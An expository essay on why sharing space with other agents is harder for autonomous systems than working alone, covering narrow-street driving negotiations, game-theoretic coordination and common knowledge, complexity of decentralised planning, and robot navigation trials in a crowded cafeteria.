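# Why sharing space with other agents is harder for autonomous systems than working alone

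## What sharing space asks of a machine, and the claims to be tested

An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, with no person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, robots that move through corridors and dining halls, and coding agents, which use a large language model to write and edit software. The word *agent* covers all of these systems and people too, so a pedestrian and the car that stops for her are both agents. Many tests cover one autonomous system at a time, but in use most of these systems work among other agents, whose choices affect what the systems can do.

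### Two cars on a narrow street

Two cars enter a street from opposite ends, and the cars parked along both sides leave room for only one to drive through. Either driver could easily drive down the street if the other weren't there. When they meet, one has to pull in between parked cars to let the other pass, and often no sign or rule determines which.

Christoph Killing, John Dolan and Adam Villaflor studied this meeting as a problem for self-driving cars. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges*, they saw the difficulty as a balance between always going, which puts people at risk, and always pulling over, which may mean never reaching the far end. The right balance depends on the other driver, and neither driver knows whether the other will stop. They modelled oncoming drivers who were more or less likely to pull over, then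 trained a driving program against them. The program beat existing methods, though only in simulation.

Driving the empty street is a *solo task*, meaning that the outcome depends on one agent's actions and on surroundings, such as a parked van, that do not respond to its plans. The oncoming driver is watching the car and will change her own plan according to what it does. With her there, the gap between the parked cars becomes a *shared space*, a place or resource that several agents need at once, so that one agent's action limits another's.

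*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes a space-sharing conflict as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same place at the same time in the near future. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), which is about testing self-driving software, includes a head-on meeting on a narrow road among its types of conflict. Markkula and colleagues use "interaction" only when both sides adjust. If a pedestrian waits while a car drives past at unchanged speed, only the pedestrian has adapted, so the two did not interact. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts this definition and adds that two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact either. The lights determine who goes and who waits, so each driver's task is close to driving alone.

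Without a light, the drivers have to do that work themselves. *Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together with those of other agents. *Negotiation* means settling who does what by signals, movement or words, with or without a formal bargain. On a narrow street, drivers negotiate mostly by movement. A driver who edges forward is claiming the gap, one who brakes early is offering it, and one who reverses to the last wide spot has given it up. If both pull in and wait, they are in a *deadlock* that one of them has to break. Drivers manage these meetings daily without formal analysis, though game theorists can describe them with a table of payoffs for going and waiting.

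Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, filmed how drivers settle who goes first on a street in Braunschweig, Germany, where widened pavements narrow the roadway by almost two metres and neither direction has priority. They coded 838 signals in 100 meetings between two cars. Apart from a handful of hand gestures, three of them apparently thanks after the fact, the drivers communicated only with the car. Of those who went through first, 42% held their speed and line. Of those who went second, 41% slowed and moved to the side, and another 25% did the same and also stopped. In 60 of the 100 meetings, the car that arrived second went through first. Schuler and colleagues suspect that this had something to do with a side road, which may have slowed drivers coming from the north. Even so, a program built on "first come, first served"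 would still have been wrong about most of the meetings.

Signals like these work only if the other driver can rely on them. Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, put 31 people in a driving simulator, where they met an automated car at a street narrowed by double-parked vehicles. The car braked to yield and held its speed to insist on going first. In half of the set-ups it also moved a metre sideways, towards the kerb when yielding and towards the centre when insisting. Nobody crashed when the car made the sideways move. The experiment then introduced a deliberate fault at a narrowing on the automated car's side only. The car signalled that it would yield, lost track of the oncoming driver thirty metres out, and drove on. Fifteen of the 31 participants trusted the signal and crashed, although all of them reported noticing that something had gone wrong.

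### A crowd and a line of code

A robot crossing a busy dining hall faces the narrow-street meeting many times over. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, described how, once the surroundings are complex enough, conventional planning software rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still or makes pointless detours, although a usable path typically exists. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman argued that better prediction of each walker would not solve it, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that even a robot that knew every person's path exactly could still freeze. People in a crowd make room for one another as they walk, so the gap the robot needs may not open until somebody sees it coming and shifts half a step. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from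 First Principles of Probability Theory*, therefore attribute the problem to modelling the robot and the people independently, and say the software has to represent the cooperation between them.

The same structure appears in software, where the shared space can be a line of code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list with a single call. One developer asks a coding agent to make the sorting ignore capital letters. Another developer, who may not know about the first, asks a second agent to add descending order. Both requests are easy, but each agent rewrites the call to suit its own request, and the two versions conflict when someone combines them, although one call could have done both jobs.

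Agents can also fail without any visible collision. In another example from the same paper, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other agent's code expects a dictionary, a different data structure. The edits combine cleanly, but the program does not work. So these agents have to agree on what the shared code means as well as on who edits it. Unlike the two drivers, though, they can exchange written messages when someone gives them a channel.

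### The comparative claim and the strong claim

Cases like these suggest two claims that are easy to confuse. The *comparative claim* is that coordinating is harder than doing the same work alone. On this claim, success falls when a fixed amount of work is split between two agents instead of given to one. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026), a test of coding agents, calls that drop the *coordination gap*. The *strong claim* is that coordination is the main bottleneck for autonomy, meaning the weakness whose removal would most extend what a system can do unsupervised.

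Either claim could be true without the other. Self-driving cars might handle contested streets far worse than empty ones, but most of their problems could still come from something else because contested streets make up a small part of a day's driving. A modest gap between shared and solo performance could also be the main bottleneck for a system that already does nearly everything well when alone.

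An early version of the strong claim about driving came from Shalev-Shwartz, Ben-Zrihem and colleagues (2016) at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction* divides the problem into sensing, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and planning, which decides what to do. The researchers thought supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) was very useful for sensing. They considered planning harder, because the situation a car faces next depends on both its own actions and those of other drivers. Even keeping a safe distance from the car ahead depends on when that car's driver brakes or accelerates.

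Later that year Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, wrote that a self-driving car needs "sophisticated negotiation skills" to overtake, give way, merge and turn. They considered sensing well understood, but driving policy, the strategy for choosing actions, less so. By their account, much of the unsolved part of driving was dealing with other road users. This still falls short of the strong claim, because the other of the two major challenges they named was guaranteeing safety against accidents so rare that a learning program can hardly learn from them. Their assessment of sensing is also ten years old.

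*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) called it critical for a car to negotiate with other vehicles, and used a highway merge as the example. The researchers hoped that software with a good policy for each challenging scenario could combine those policies to drive whole journeys. If most of the challenging scenarios are encounters with other vehicles, like the merge, that hope comes close to the strong claim.

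Khatua and colleagues say more bluntly that, when several agents develop software, "coordination, not raw coding ability, is a central bottleneck". They base this on finding that pairs of leading models succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. They expect the same in any field where roles and resources conflict and agents have only partial information. But the claim covers only work that several agents do together, so a sceptic can reply that the remedy is to give both jobs to one agent.

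Mediratta and colleagues respond that in a large codebase the requests come from separate people who may not know of each other, and that gathering thousands of requests in one place would create a queue and a single point of failure. They call such work multi-agent by necessity. The narrow street is a clear case, since no dispatcher controls both cars. How far the strong claim applies to coding agents depends a good deal on how much of their work is like this.

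The popular form of the claim appeared again in November 2026, when the robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the car site InsideEVs, Hogan called driving a social behaviour and said this was "always going to be the hard part". But Hogan also wrote that the cars seem very adept in normal conditions and get into trouble when something unexpected happens.

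That second remark expresses the rival view, that perception, rare situations or basic skill limit autonomy more than dealings with other agents do. Dolan, who worked on the narrow-street program, leans this way about driving in general. He says that testing brings out the last percent of cases and that engineers handle the corner cases as they find them. An older report by The Information on Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, described cars that slowed or stopped for a roadside bush because their software mistook it for an obstacle, an error that involved no other agent. The coding version of this view is that agents often write wrong code.

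The two camps also classify their examples differently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing about edge cases for self-driving cars, drew many of them from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His list of unusual situations includes the narrow street again, a two-way street with a single usable lane, where one car has to pull over somehow.

### What evidence could separate the claims

The most direct way to test whether sharing space is harder than working alone is to hold the workload fixed. Khatua and colleagues have either one agent add two features to a program or two agents add one each, then run the same tests on the result. If the pairs fail more often, the difficulty of the features cannot be the reason. However, the single agent reads both requests while each agent in a pair reads only its own, so missing information may explain some of the gap. Mediratta and colleagues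 add a condition in which each agent also gets its partner's request word for word, along with a message channel. Any gap that remains in that condition has a cause other than not knowing the partner's request.

In a simulation, an experimenter could have one program steer both cars down the narrow street, then give each car its own copy of the program and compare the results. On a real street, the available comparison is with the same street when it is empty, but driving down an empty street is an easier task, not the same task done alone.

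The size of a gap doesn't show how much of a system's trouble it accounts for. Finding that out requires counting failures by cause, including causes other than coordination. Khatua and colleagues sorted failed runs into failures of expectation, commitment and communication, and *AECP* (2026), a later proposal for how coding agents should exchange information, starts from this scheme. All three are coordination failures, so the scheme can't be used to compare coordination with bad code as a cause. Mediratta and colleagues separate the two. They record a *competence failure* when an agent's work fails its own tests, and an *integration failure* when both halves pass alone but no combination of them passes.

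A crash can be hard to attribute to perception or coordination alone. The fault in the Munich simulator began in perception, when the car lost track of the oncoming driver. It led to crashes through coordination, because the driver had believed the signal to go. An investigator could classify those fifteen crashes either way. Crash counts also miss the opposite error, in which a car avoids crashes by pulling over for everyone but never gets down the street. The strong claim is about what would happen if the weakness were gone, which past failures can only suggest. Better evidence comes from settings where someone removed the need to coordinate, as a traffic light does, and measured how much the system gained.

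It also matters whether more capable systems coordinate better. If they do, coordination may be a skill that improves with general progress, and the gap between solo and paired performance will shrink without special effort. If the gap stays wide while solo scores climb, coordination is a separate weakness, and Khatua and colleagues have good grounds for asking researchers to shift from individual capability to what they call social intelligence. Measuring the gap in percentage points can mislead when models differ in solo ability. A model that fails almost every task alone can't score much lower in a pair, which is why the weakest model they tested showed hardly any gap. If one system drops from 80% alone to 40% in a pair, and another from 10% to 5%, the first has lost eight times as many points, but each has kept half of its solo performance.

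## Theory: what changes when others are also deciding

### The narrow street as a game

Suppose two drivers reach a gap in a narrow street together and choose at the same moment whether to go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets through at once and scores 3, while the second gets through a little later and scores 1. If both yield, nobody moves and each scores 0. If both go, they collide and each scores −10. The scores are illustrative, and driver A's comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

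| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

On an empty street, a driver's best action is always to go, which scores 3. When B is coming the other way, A's best action depends on what B does. If B is about to go, A should yield and score 1 instead of −10. If B is about to yield, A should go and score 3 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. This game has two, one where A goes and B yields and one where B goes and A yields, and each gives the pair a total of 4 points.

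In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Say B goes with probability p. Going is then worth −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p to A, and yielding is worth p. These are equal when p = 3/14, or about 21%, so A has no reason to prefer either action. The table is symmetrical, so B has no preference either when A goes 3/14 of the time. Both go and collide in 9 of every 196 meetings (4.6%), and both yield in 121 (61.7%), which is a standoff. The remaining 66 (33.7%) end in a smooth pass. Each driver averages 3/14 of a point, one fourteenth of the 3 points she would get on an empty street.

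That result is poor, and it is the only equilibrium in which both drivers follow the same strategy. This matters for self-driving cars because two cars from one company may run the same program. If the program contains no randomness and both cars see mirror images of the same scene, they will make the same choice, and both matching choices are bad. Independent randomness helps only a little. The best p for a designer to set for both cars is 1/7, which gives each car an average of 2/7 of a point. A coin toss that both cars can see works better. If the northbound car goes on heads and the southbound car goes on tails, each averages 2 points.

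Sharing the street causes two losses. The drop from 3 to 2 comes from the width of the road, since somebody has to wait under any arrangement. The further drop from 2 to 0.21, which is 64% of the total loss in this example, comes from not having settled who waits. This second drop is the coordination gap, because a single program steering both cars would also average 2 per car.

A larger penalty for crashing makes collisions rarer but deadlock more common. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points instead of 10, the equilibrium probability of going falls to 3/1,004, or about 0.3%. Collisions drop to roughly nine in a million meetings, but both drivers yield in 99.4% of them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. The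 paper points out that such caution works well with human drivers, who take the initiative, but ends in deadlock when both cars behave alike.

Real drivers can decide more than once, and several models allow for that. In *Robotic Wireless Networks in a Narrow Alley* (2015), two vehicles choose in each time slot whether to move forward, wait or reverse. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same point along a row of squares. On each turn, both choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two). The modellers solve the game backwards from the end, giving each position the value of the game that follows from it.

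In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the gap closes, with the chance per turn rising towards one half. Once one side visibly slows, even for a moment, and the other doesn't, the symmetry is broken. Both then go fast for the rest of the meeting, and the one that held speed passes first. But the method works only because, until the end, each side keeps a small chance of not yielding, and a car designer has to decide whether to accept that risk.

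### Why skill does not choose the outcome

Two drivers who reason identically can crash. Suppose each expects the other to yield, so both go. If both think one step further, each expects the other to go, so both yield. With one more step, each expects the other to yield, and both go again. Extra thinking only switches them between these two outcomes and never leads to one driver going while the other yields.

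They get out by relying on something outside the payoffs that both can see and both connect with the same outcome. Suppose everyone on a hill lets the uphill car through. The downhill driver does best by yielding because she expects the other to come, and the uphill driver does best by going because he expects her to yield, so nobody has to enforce the rule. The opposite rule would have worked equally well, which makes this a *convention*, a shared rule for choosing between equally good ways of coordinating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), neither general rational considerations nor the nature of things determines the choice among such alternatives. Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would serve them as well if everyone did it.

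The modern account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed them as regularities of behaviour that solve a group's coordination problems. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this arguably still the received view, but makes the case that one person can also have conventions, between her past and future selves. Lewis built on David Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat. They have to keep time with each other to move at all, and they do so without any spoken agreement.

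Unlike the rowers, who want the same thing, the two drivers have partly conflicting interests, because each would rather be the one who goes. A convention still holds once it is in place, because a driver who breaks it alone risks a payoff of −10, but each driver has a reason to interpret unclear cases in her own favour.

A convention can also fail between two competent agents if they have learned opposite rules, even though each rule works well when an agent is paired with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues found this among language-model agents in very simple games.

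Even a settled equilibrium can be fragile. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a parent and child about to cross a road as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or stop. The best equilibrium for the vehicle is to keep its speed while the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the vehicle scores −50 and the family −100, so even a low probability of that sharply lowers the vehicle's expected score. By the same arithmetic, going beats yielding on the narrow street only while the chance that the other driver goes is below 3/14. A driver therefore needs to be about 79% sure that the other will yield before she goes. With the 1,000-point crash, she needs to be 99.7% sure.

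### Beliefs about beliefs

That threshold makes each driver's decision depend on a guess about the other's guess. A should go only if she thinks B is unlikely to. B applies the same test to her, so to predict what he will do, she has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to go. His estimate depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same regress with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) analyzes the case of a store with four floors, where every floor is an equally good place to meet. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident that Liz will, and she will go there only if she is confident that he will, so he needs to be confident that she is confident he will go. If each picks a floor at random, they meet one time in four. If both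 love coffee and each knows the other does, they will probably meet at the coffee bar.

*Common knowledge* would end the regress completely. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. If each student in a class knows that the teacher will be late but believes that nobody else does, the fact is not common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once one of them says it aloud to the class. In Lewis's theory, people follow a convention when their common knowledge gives them reason to play their part in one equilibrium and no other.

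A natural remedy is for the two drivers to communicate. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, showed how little an unreliable signal can guarantee, using a puzzle about two generals that the computer scientist Jim Gray had introduced. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

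General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges in turn, A can't be sure that message arrived either.

No number of messages is enough to solve this problem. Suppose some number of delivered messages were just enough. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if it never came, so the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, and with no messages the generals have no plan to attack. A plan that meets the conditions therefore never leads to an attack, even if every messenger gets through.

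The general theorem assumes that, from any moment on, every later message may fail to arrive, and that an agent that hears nothing cannot rule out that its own messages have failed. Under these conditions, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Halpern and Moses prove the same for channels that always deliver but with no limit on the delay. Even a small, bounded uncertainty about the delay is enough to prevent common knowledge. If a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second to reach, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels. But if both sides can read the same clock, a message stamped with its sending time does become common knowledge once the longest possible delay has passed.

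Drivers coordinate all day by flashing their headlights, although the generals' problem, taken literally, implies that they could never be sure enough to move. Halpern, in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, traces the generals' failure to two facts: they can't get common knowledge, and their task requires it. Most tasks don't require it. Halpern and Moses say that only guaranteed, perfectly simultaneous coordination does, and that generals who accept a high probability of coordinating can achieve one. Suppose A drops the rule against attacking without certainty, sends three messengers with the same order, and then attacks regardless. If each messenger gets through nine times in ten, independently of the others, B misses the order one time in a thousand.

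Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the models get rational behaviour wrong, since they predict no attack in situations where attacking together would be sensible. He blames their assumption that the agents have common knowledge of one another's rationality. The essay *contra common knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less for coordination than people usually say.

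The narrow street is also an easier problem than the hills. One driver can wait until she sees the other car stop before setting off, so the drivers don't need to act simultaneously, and her doubt delays her but doesn't cause a crash. The theorem rules out very little in that meeting. It matters more for agents that must commit at the same moment over a channel that drops or delays messages, when acting alone would do serious harm.

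### Partners who learn

Recordings of oncoming drivers are a less dependable guide to future behaviour than recordings of parked vans, because the drivers were responding to whoever was in the other car. Suppose a company records a thousand meetings on narrow streets with its own staff at the wheel and finds that oncoming drivers yield in half of them. It then releases a car that always yields. According to the table, the best reply to such a car is to go every time. Once local drivers learn that the car always yields, the recorded rate no longer describes how they behave towards it. If the engineers then retrain the program on new recordings, the data will show oncoming drivers who never yield, which looks like a good reason to keep yielding even though the car's own policy caused that behaviour.

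Soni and Fox describe one way the freezing robot problem can arise. If a robot always stops for pedestrians, they learn that they can always step in front of it, and it ends up going nowhere. This can happen even if the robot predicts people accurately, whereas in another account the robot stops because its own predictions leave no safe path.

Their experiment produced a small sign of the effect, though it did not follow anyone's learning over weeks. Each of 27 volunteers crossed 20 times in front of a small autonomous vehicle playing Sequential Chicken, while a safety passenger held a switch that cut the motors when released. Three crossings ended in emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would not have pushed so hard without that safeguard. Three stops prove little about city streets, but these pedestrians did change their behaviour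 because they knew something would stop the vehicle.

The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best when it treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. In ordinary traffic, Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second and was not legally allowed to touch anyone, so they suspect that people were mostly avoiding getting uncomfortably close to it. An engineer who applied the three-second figure to pedestrians in general would make the same mistake as the company with its thousand recordings.

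### How joint plans grow

Two drivers with two actions each make four combinations. The number grows quickly with more agents, because each agent's actions can combine with all the actions of the others. If six agents at a junction can each stop, slow down, hold speed, speed up or move sideways, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions at a single moment. Over three consecutive moments there are about 3.8 trillion sequences, compared with 125 for one agent alone. A planner doesn't have to consider them all, since a cyclist leaving the junction may not affect the car's next move, but it does have to work out which agents it can ignore.

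Computer scientists measure this kind of growth with standard models of planning. In a Markov decision process (MDP), one agent sees the complete state of its surroundings at every step, knows the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and tries to maximise its total reward. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only clues about the state. The decentralised version, the Dec-POMDP, has several agents, each with its own clues, and the outcome depends on what all of them do. They share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest. A plan gives each agent a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far.

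Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the decentralised model and worked out how hard it is to solve. The 2013 date refers to an online copy, and a journal version with Robert Givan appeared in 2002. They asked whether any plan earns at least a given expected reward in a given number of steps. Their results hold when there are fewer steps than possible states, the number of agents is fixed, and the probabilities and rewards are simple numbers. The results for one agent date from 1987.

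| Who acts, and on what information | Model | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | MDP | P-complete: solvable in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One agent with partial information | POMDP | PSPACE-complete: probably no such method |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial information | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete: certainly no such method |
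| Three or more agents whose observations together reveal the state | Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete: certainly no such method |

The conference paper left the two-agent case of the last row open. According to Bernstein and colleagues, exact methods for the decentralised problems probably need doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exact methods for a single agent with partial information need only exponential time. This comparison no longer holds if the number of steps has no limit, because some versions of the one-agent problem are then undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

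The proof shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Two agents must cover an enormous grid with tiles, under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each names a tile without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or if the positions are neighbours and their tiles don't fit together. One agent that saw both positions would only need to choose two tiles that suit each other. The separated agents can be sure of not losing a point only if they agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid, which may be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. Each has to prepare for every position the other might be shown, because it won't know which one it is.

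Planning paths for many robots is harder for a different reason, even when a single planner knows everything. For one robot on a map of discrete positions, a computer can quickly find the shortest path by searching outwards from the start. In *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, Yu and LaValle (2015) studied many robots moving in steps on such a map, each with its own destination. No two robots may occupy the same position or swap places along one link. It is NP-hard to minimize any one of the total arrival time, the last arrival time, the total distance, or the longest distance travelled by a single robot. This means that no known method solves every case quickly, and none exists unless P = NP.

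Their proof builds maps from hundreds of linked copies of the narrow street, in which robots travelling in opposite directions need the same corridors. A robot that takes the upper corridor of a pair closes it to oncoming traffic, so each choice of direction limits the next. If the robots have no separate destinations and any robot may fill any place, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

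With several robots, a designer has to choose what makes a plan "best". In one of Yu and LaValle's examples, three robots on a loop can all travel clockwise or all travel anticlockwise. When one stretch of the loop is ten steps long, clockwise travel brings the last robot home at step 11, and the three arrival times add up to 23. Anticlockwise travel brings the last robot home at step 14, but the total is 22. No plan minimizes both the last arrival time and the total.

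### How far the theory reaches

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no method will quickly find the best plan for every possible problem, but not that the problems on an ordinary street are among the hard ones. The payoff table for two drivers is small enough to solve by hand. In a companion paper of 2015 with the same main title, Yu and LaValle give methods that find near-optimal plans for hundreds of robots in crowded spaces, often within seconds. Finding a plan that works, even if it isn't the best, is a largely solved problem. A driver who lets one car too many through loses a few seconds but has still coordinated with the others.

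The decentralised results depend on agents having different information, which they can often pool. If they could share everything they see instantly and without penalty, one planner could choose actions for all of them as if they were a single agent. The planner would face just as many joint actions, but would not have to prepare for everything a partner might have seen. Air traffic controllers and warehouse systems depend on a similar kind of pooling. In the narrow street example, pooling information under one planner raises the score from 0.21 points per car to 2.

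A rule can handle much of this coordination without a planner. Halpern and Moses repeat an observation by Clark and Marshall that the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers. A traffic light acts as a public coin toss that both drivers know how to read, so they don't have to guess at each other's guesses. Builders can also change the space. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, showed that the planning problem stays hard on maps that can be drawn flat without crossing lines. He concluded that, with many robots, designers should reduce the sharing of paths in opposite directions, as highways and elevated junctions do.

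According to the theory, sharing a space with other agents adds a difficulty that the same work under one controller would not have. This added difficulty is large when agents act at the same moment, cannot share what they know, and have no rule for choosing between equally good outcomes. Whether sharing space is much harder in general also depends on how often systems meet these conditions, which no proof can settle.

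A rule helps only if both sides know it and interpret the scene the same way. Under "whoever arrives first goes first," two cars that reach the gap within half a second of each other may disagree about which was first. Other drivers may not follow the rule at all, as many in Braunschweig did not.

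## Experiments with robots moving through crowds

Nobody has right of way in a cafeteria at lunchtime. People cross paths and work out who goes first by slightly changing pace and direction. A robot crossing the same floor has no rule to follow either, so it has to predict where everyone will be a few seconds later.

### How a robot freezes

The simplest planning software predicts each person's movement separately. It measures a person's position and velocity, projects them forward at that velocity, and widens the region where they might be the further ahead it predicts. If the velocity could be off by 0.3 metres a second in any direction, then after five seconds the person could be anywhere in a circle of about 7 square metres. Trautman's robot had to cross a 20-square-metre stretch of cafeteria, which is about the combined area of three such circles. The planner treats a path through a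 circle as a likely collision, so with three people nearby it may find no acceptable path, and the robot freezes.

An obvious way to fix the freezing robot problem is to reduce the robot's uncertainty about where people will walk. Some groups built better models of pedestrian movement. Others held the uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot would soon look again and replan. Both approaches can work in a thin crowd.

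Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that a robot will freeze in a dense crowd even if it knows exactly where every person will walk, and Trautman set out the proof in his thesis. The robot must find a path through whatever space those people's fixed paths leave free. Each extra person takes up some of the floor, so the best remaining path keeps getting worse as the crowd grows, until the robot freezes. Uncertainty about where people will walk can only make this worse.

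A few people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot leave it no gap, even when the room isn't packed and all of them would gladly let it through. Trautman found a recorded example of a group and a lone pedestrian walking towards each other. The group's projected paths ran straight on, side by side, but its members moved apart once they saw her.

A perfect forecast of how people will move would include how they react to the robot. That forecast would depend on the robot's own plan, so the software could no longer predict the people first and plan afterwards. The disagreement is therefore more about whether forecasts should account for the robot than about how accurate they are.

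### A joint forecast of robot and crowd

Trautman considered two ways of putting it there. The software could predict how people will move given the robot's path, but this amounts to assuming that everyone will give way, and he thought it would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. He preferred a joint probability, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

p(all paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

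Each p on the right gives the probability of one agent's path, considered alone. Trautman modelled these with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves, and fitted the ones for people to recorded walks. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new part is ψ, which makes paths on which agents avoid each other more probable. For two agents a distance d apart at some moment, it contributes the factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where α sets the strength of the avoidance and h the safety margin. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.87 if they are 2h apart. The software multiplies these factors over every pair and every moment, so one near-collision makes a whole set of paths improbable. The method is called *interacting Gaussian processes*.

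An example shows why this leads to cooperation. A robot and a woman meet head-on and need two steps of sideways distance between them. Suppose that, on a bell curve, one step aside has a relative probability of 0.61 and two steps 0.14. If the robot takes both steps, the pair of paths has a relative probability of 0.14. If each takes one step, it is 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.37. Sharing the swerve is more probable, so the robot takes one step and predicts that she will take the other. It then observes her again and recalculates. If she keeps walking straight, the new observations eventually outweigh the prediction, and the robot goes round her.

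Later work has kept the joint forecast but changed the mathematics. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) uses an equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random, as the two drivers on the narrow street did, because a robot that expects one definite action from each person moves too assertively.

### The cafeteria trials

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot travelled six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while five to thirty people got their lunch. The team attempted about 800 runs in about three months and collected 488. Diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot in a crowd, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

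Four programs took turns steering the robot. The *noncooperative planner* predicted each person's movement separately, with several possible destinations for each. The basic joint planner used the formula above with one destination per person, and the multi-goal joint planner used it with several. A reactive planner drove straight ahead at the fastest speed that looked safe. Six people also steered the robot by remote control, for 85 runs. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was acting to avoid a collision. Any run with such a stop counted as unsafe.

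| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe at equal crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic joint | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Multi-goal joint | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues concluded that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal one. But the noncooperative planner also faced denser crowds, with about 46% of its runs in the four densest bands of their chart, compared with 19% for the multi-goal planner. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate in each band to the noncooperative planner's mix of runs. This reduces the multi-goal planner's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 2, though even that figure is rough because some bands hold only two or three runs.

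The basic joint planner was safer than the noncooperative planner, even though it used a cruder model of where individuals were going. The noncooperative planner behaved as if nobody could see the robot and tended to creep along the walls, which the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting.

The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, but it slowed badly as the room filled. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all five of the multi-goal planner's runs were unsafe.

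The study's abstract describes the multi-goal planner as comparable to the human operators at close to one person per square metre, referring to travel time. The operators did better at every density, and by definition they never needed an emergency stop, so the trials can't be used to independently compare their safety with the software's.

### Runs against recorded pedestrians

Trautman and Patel later tested a faster version of the joint planner on recorded crowds. They removed one pedestrian from a recording and had each program make that person's journey while everyone else walked exactly as before, so they could compare the program directly with the person it replaced. They counted how often a program came closer to somebody than 21 centimetres, the closest any two people had passed in the data.

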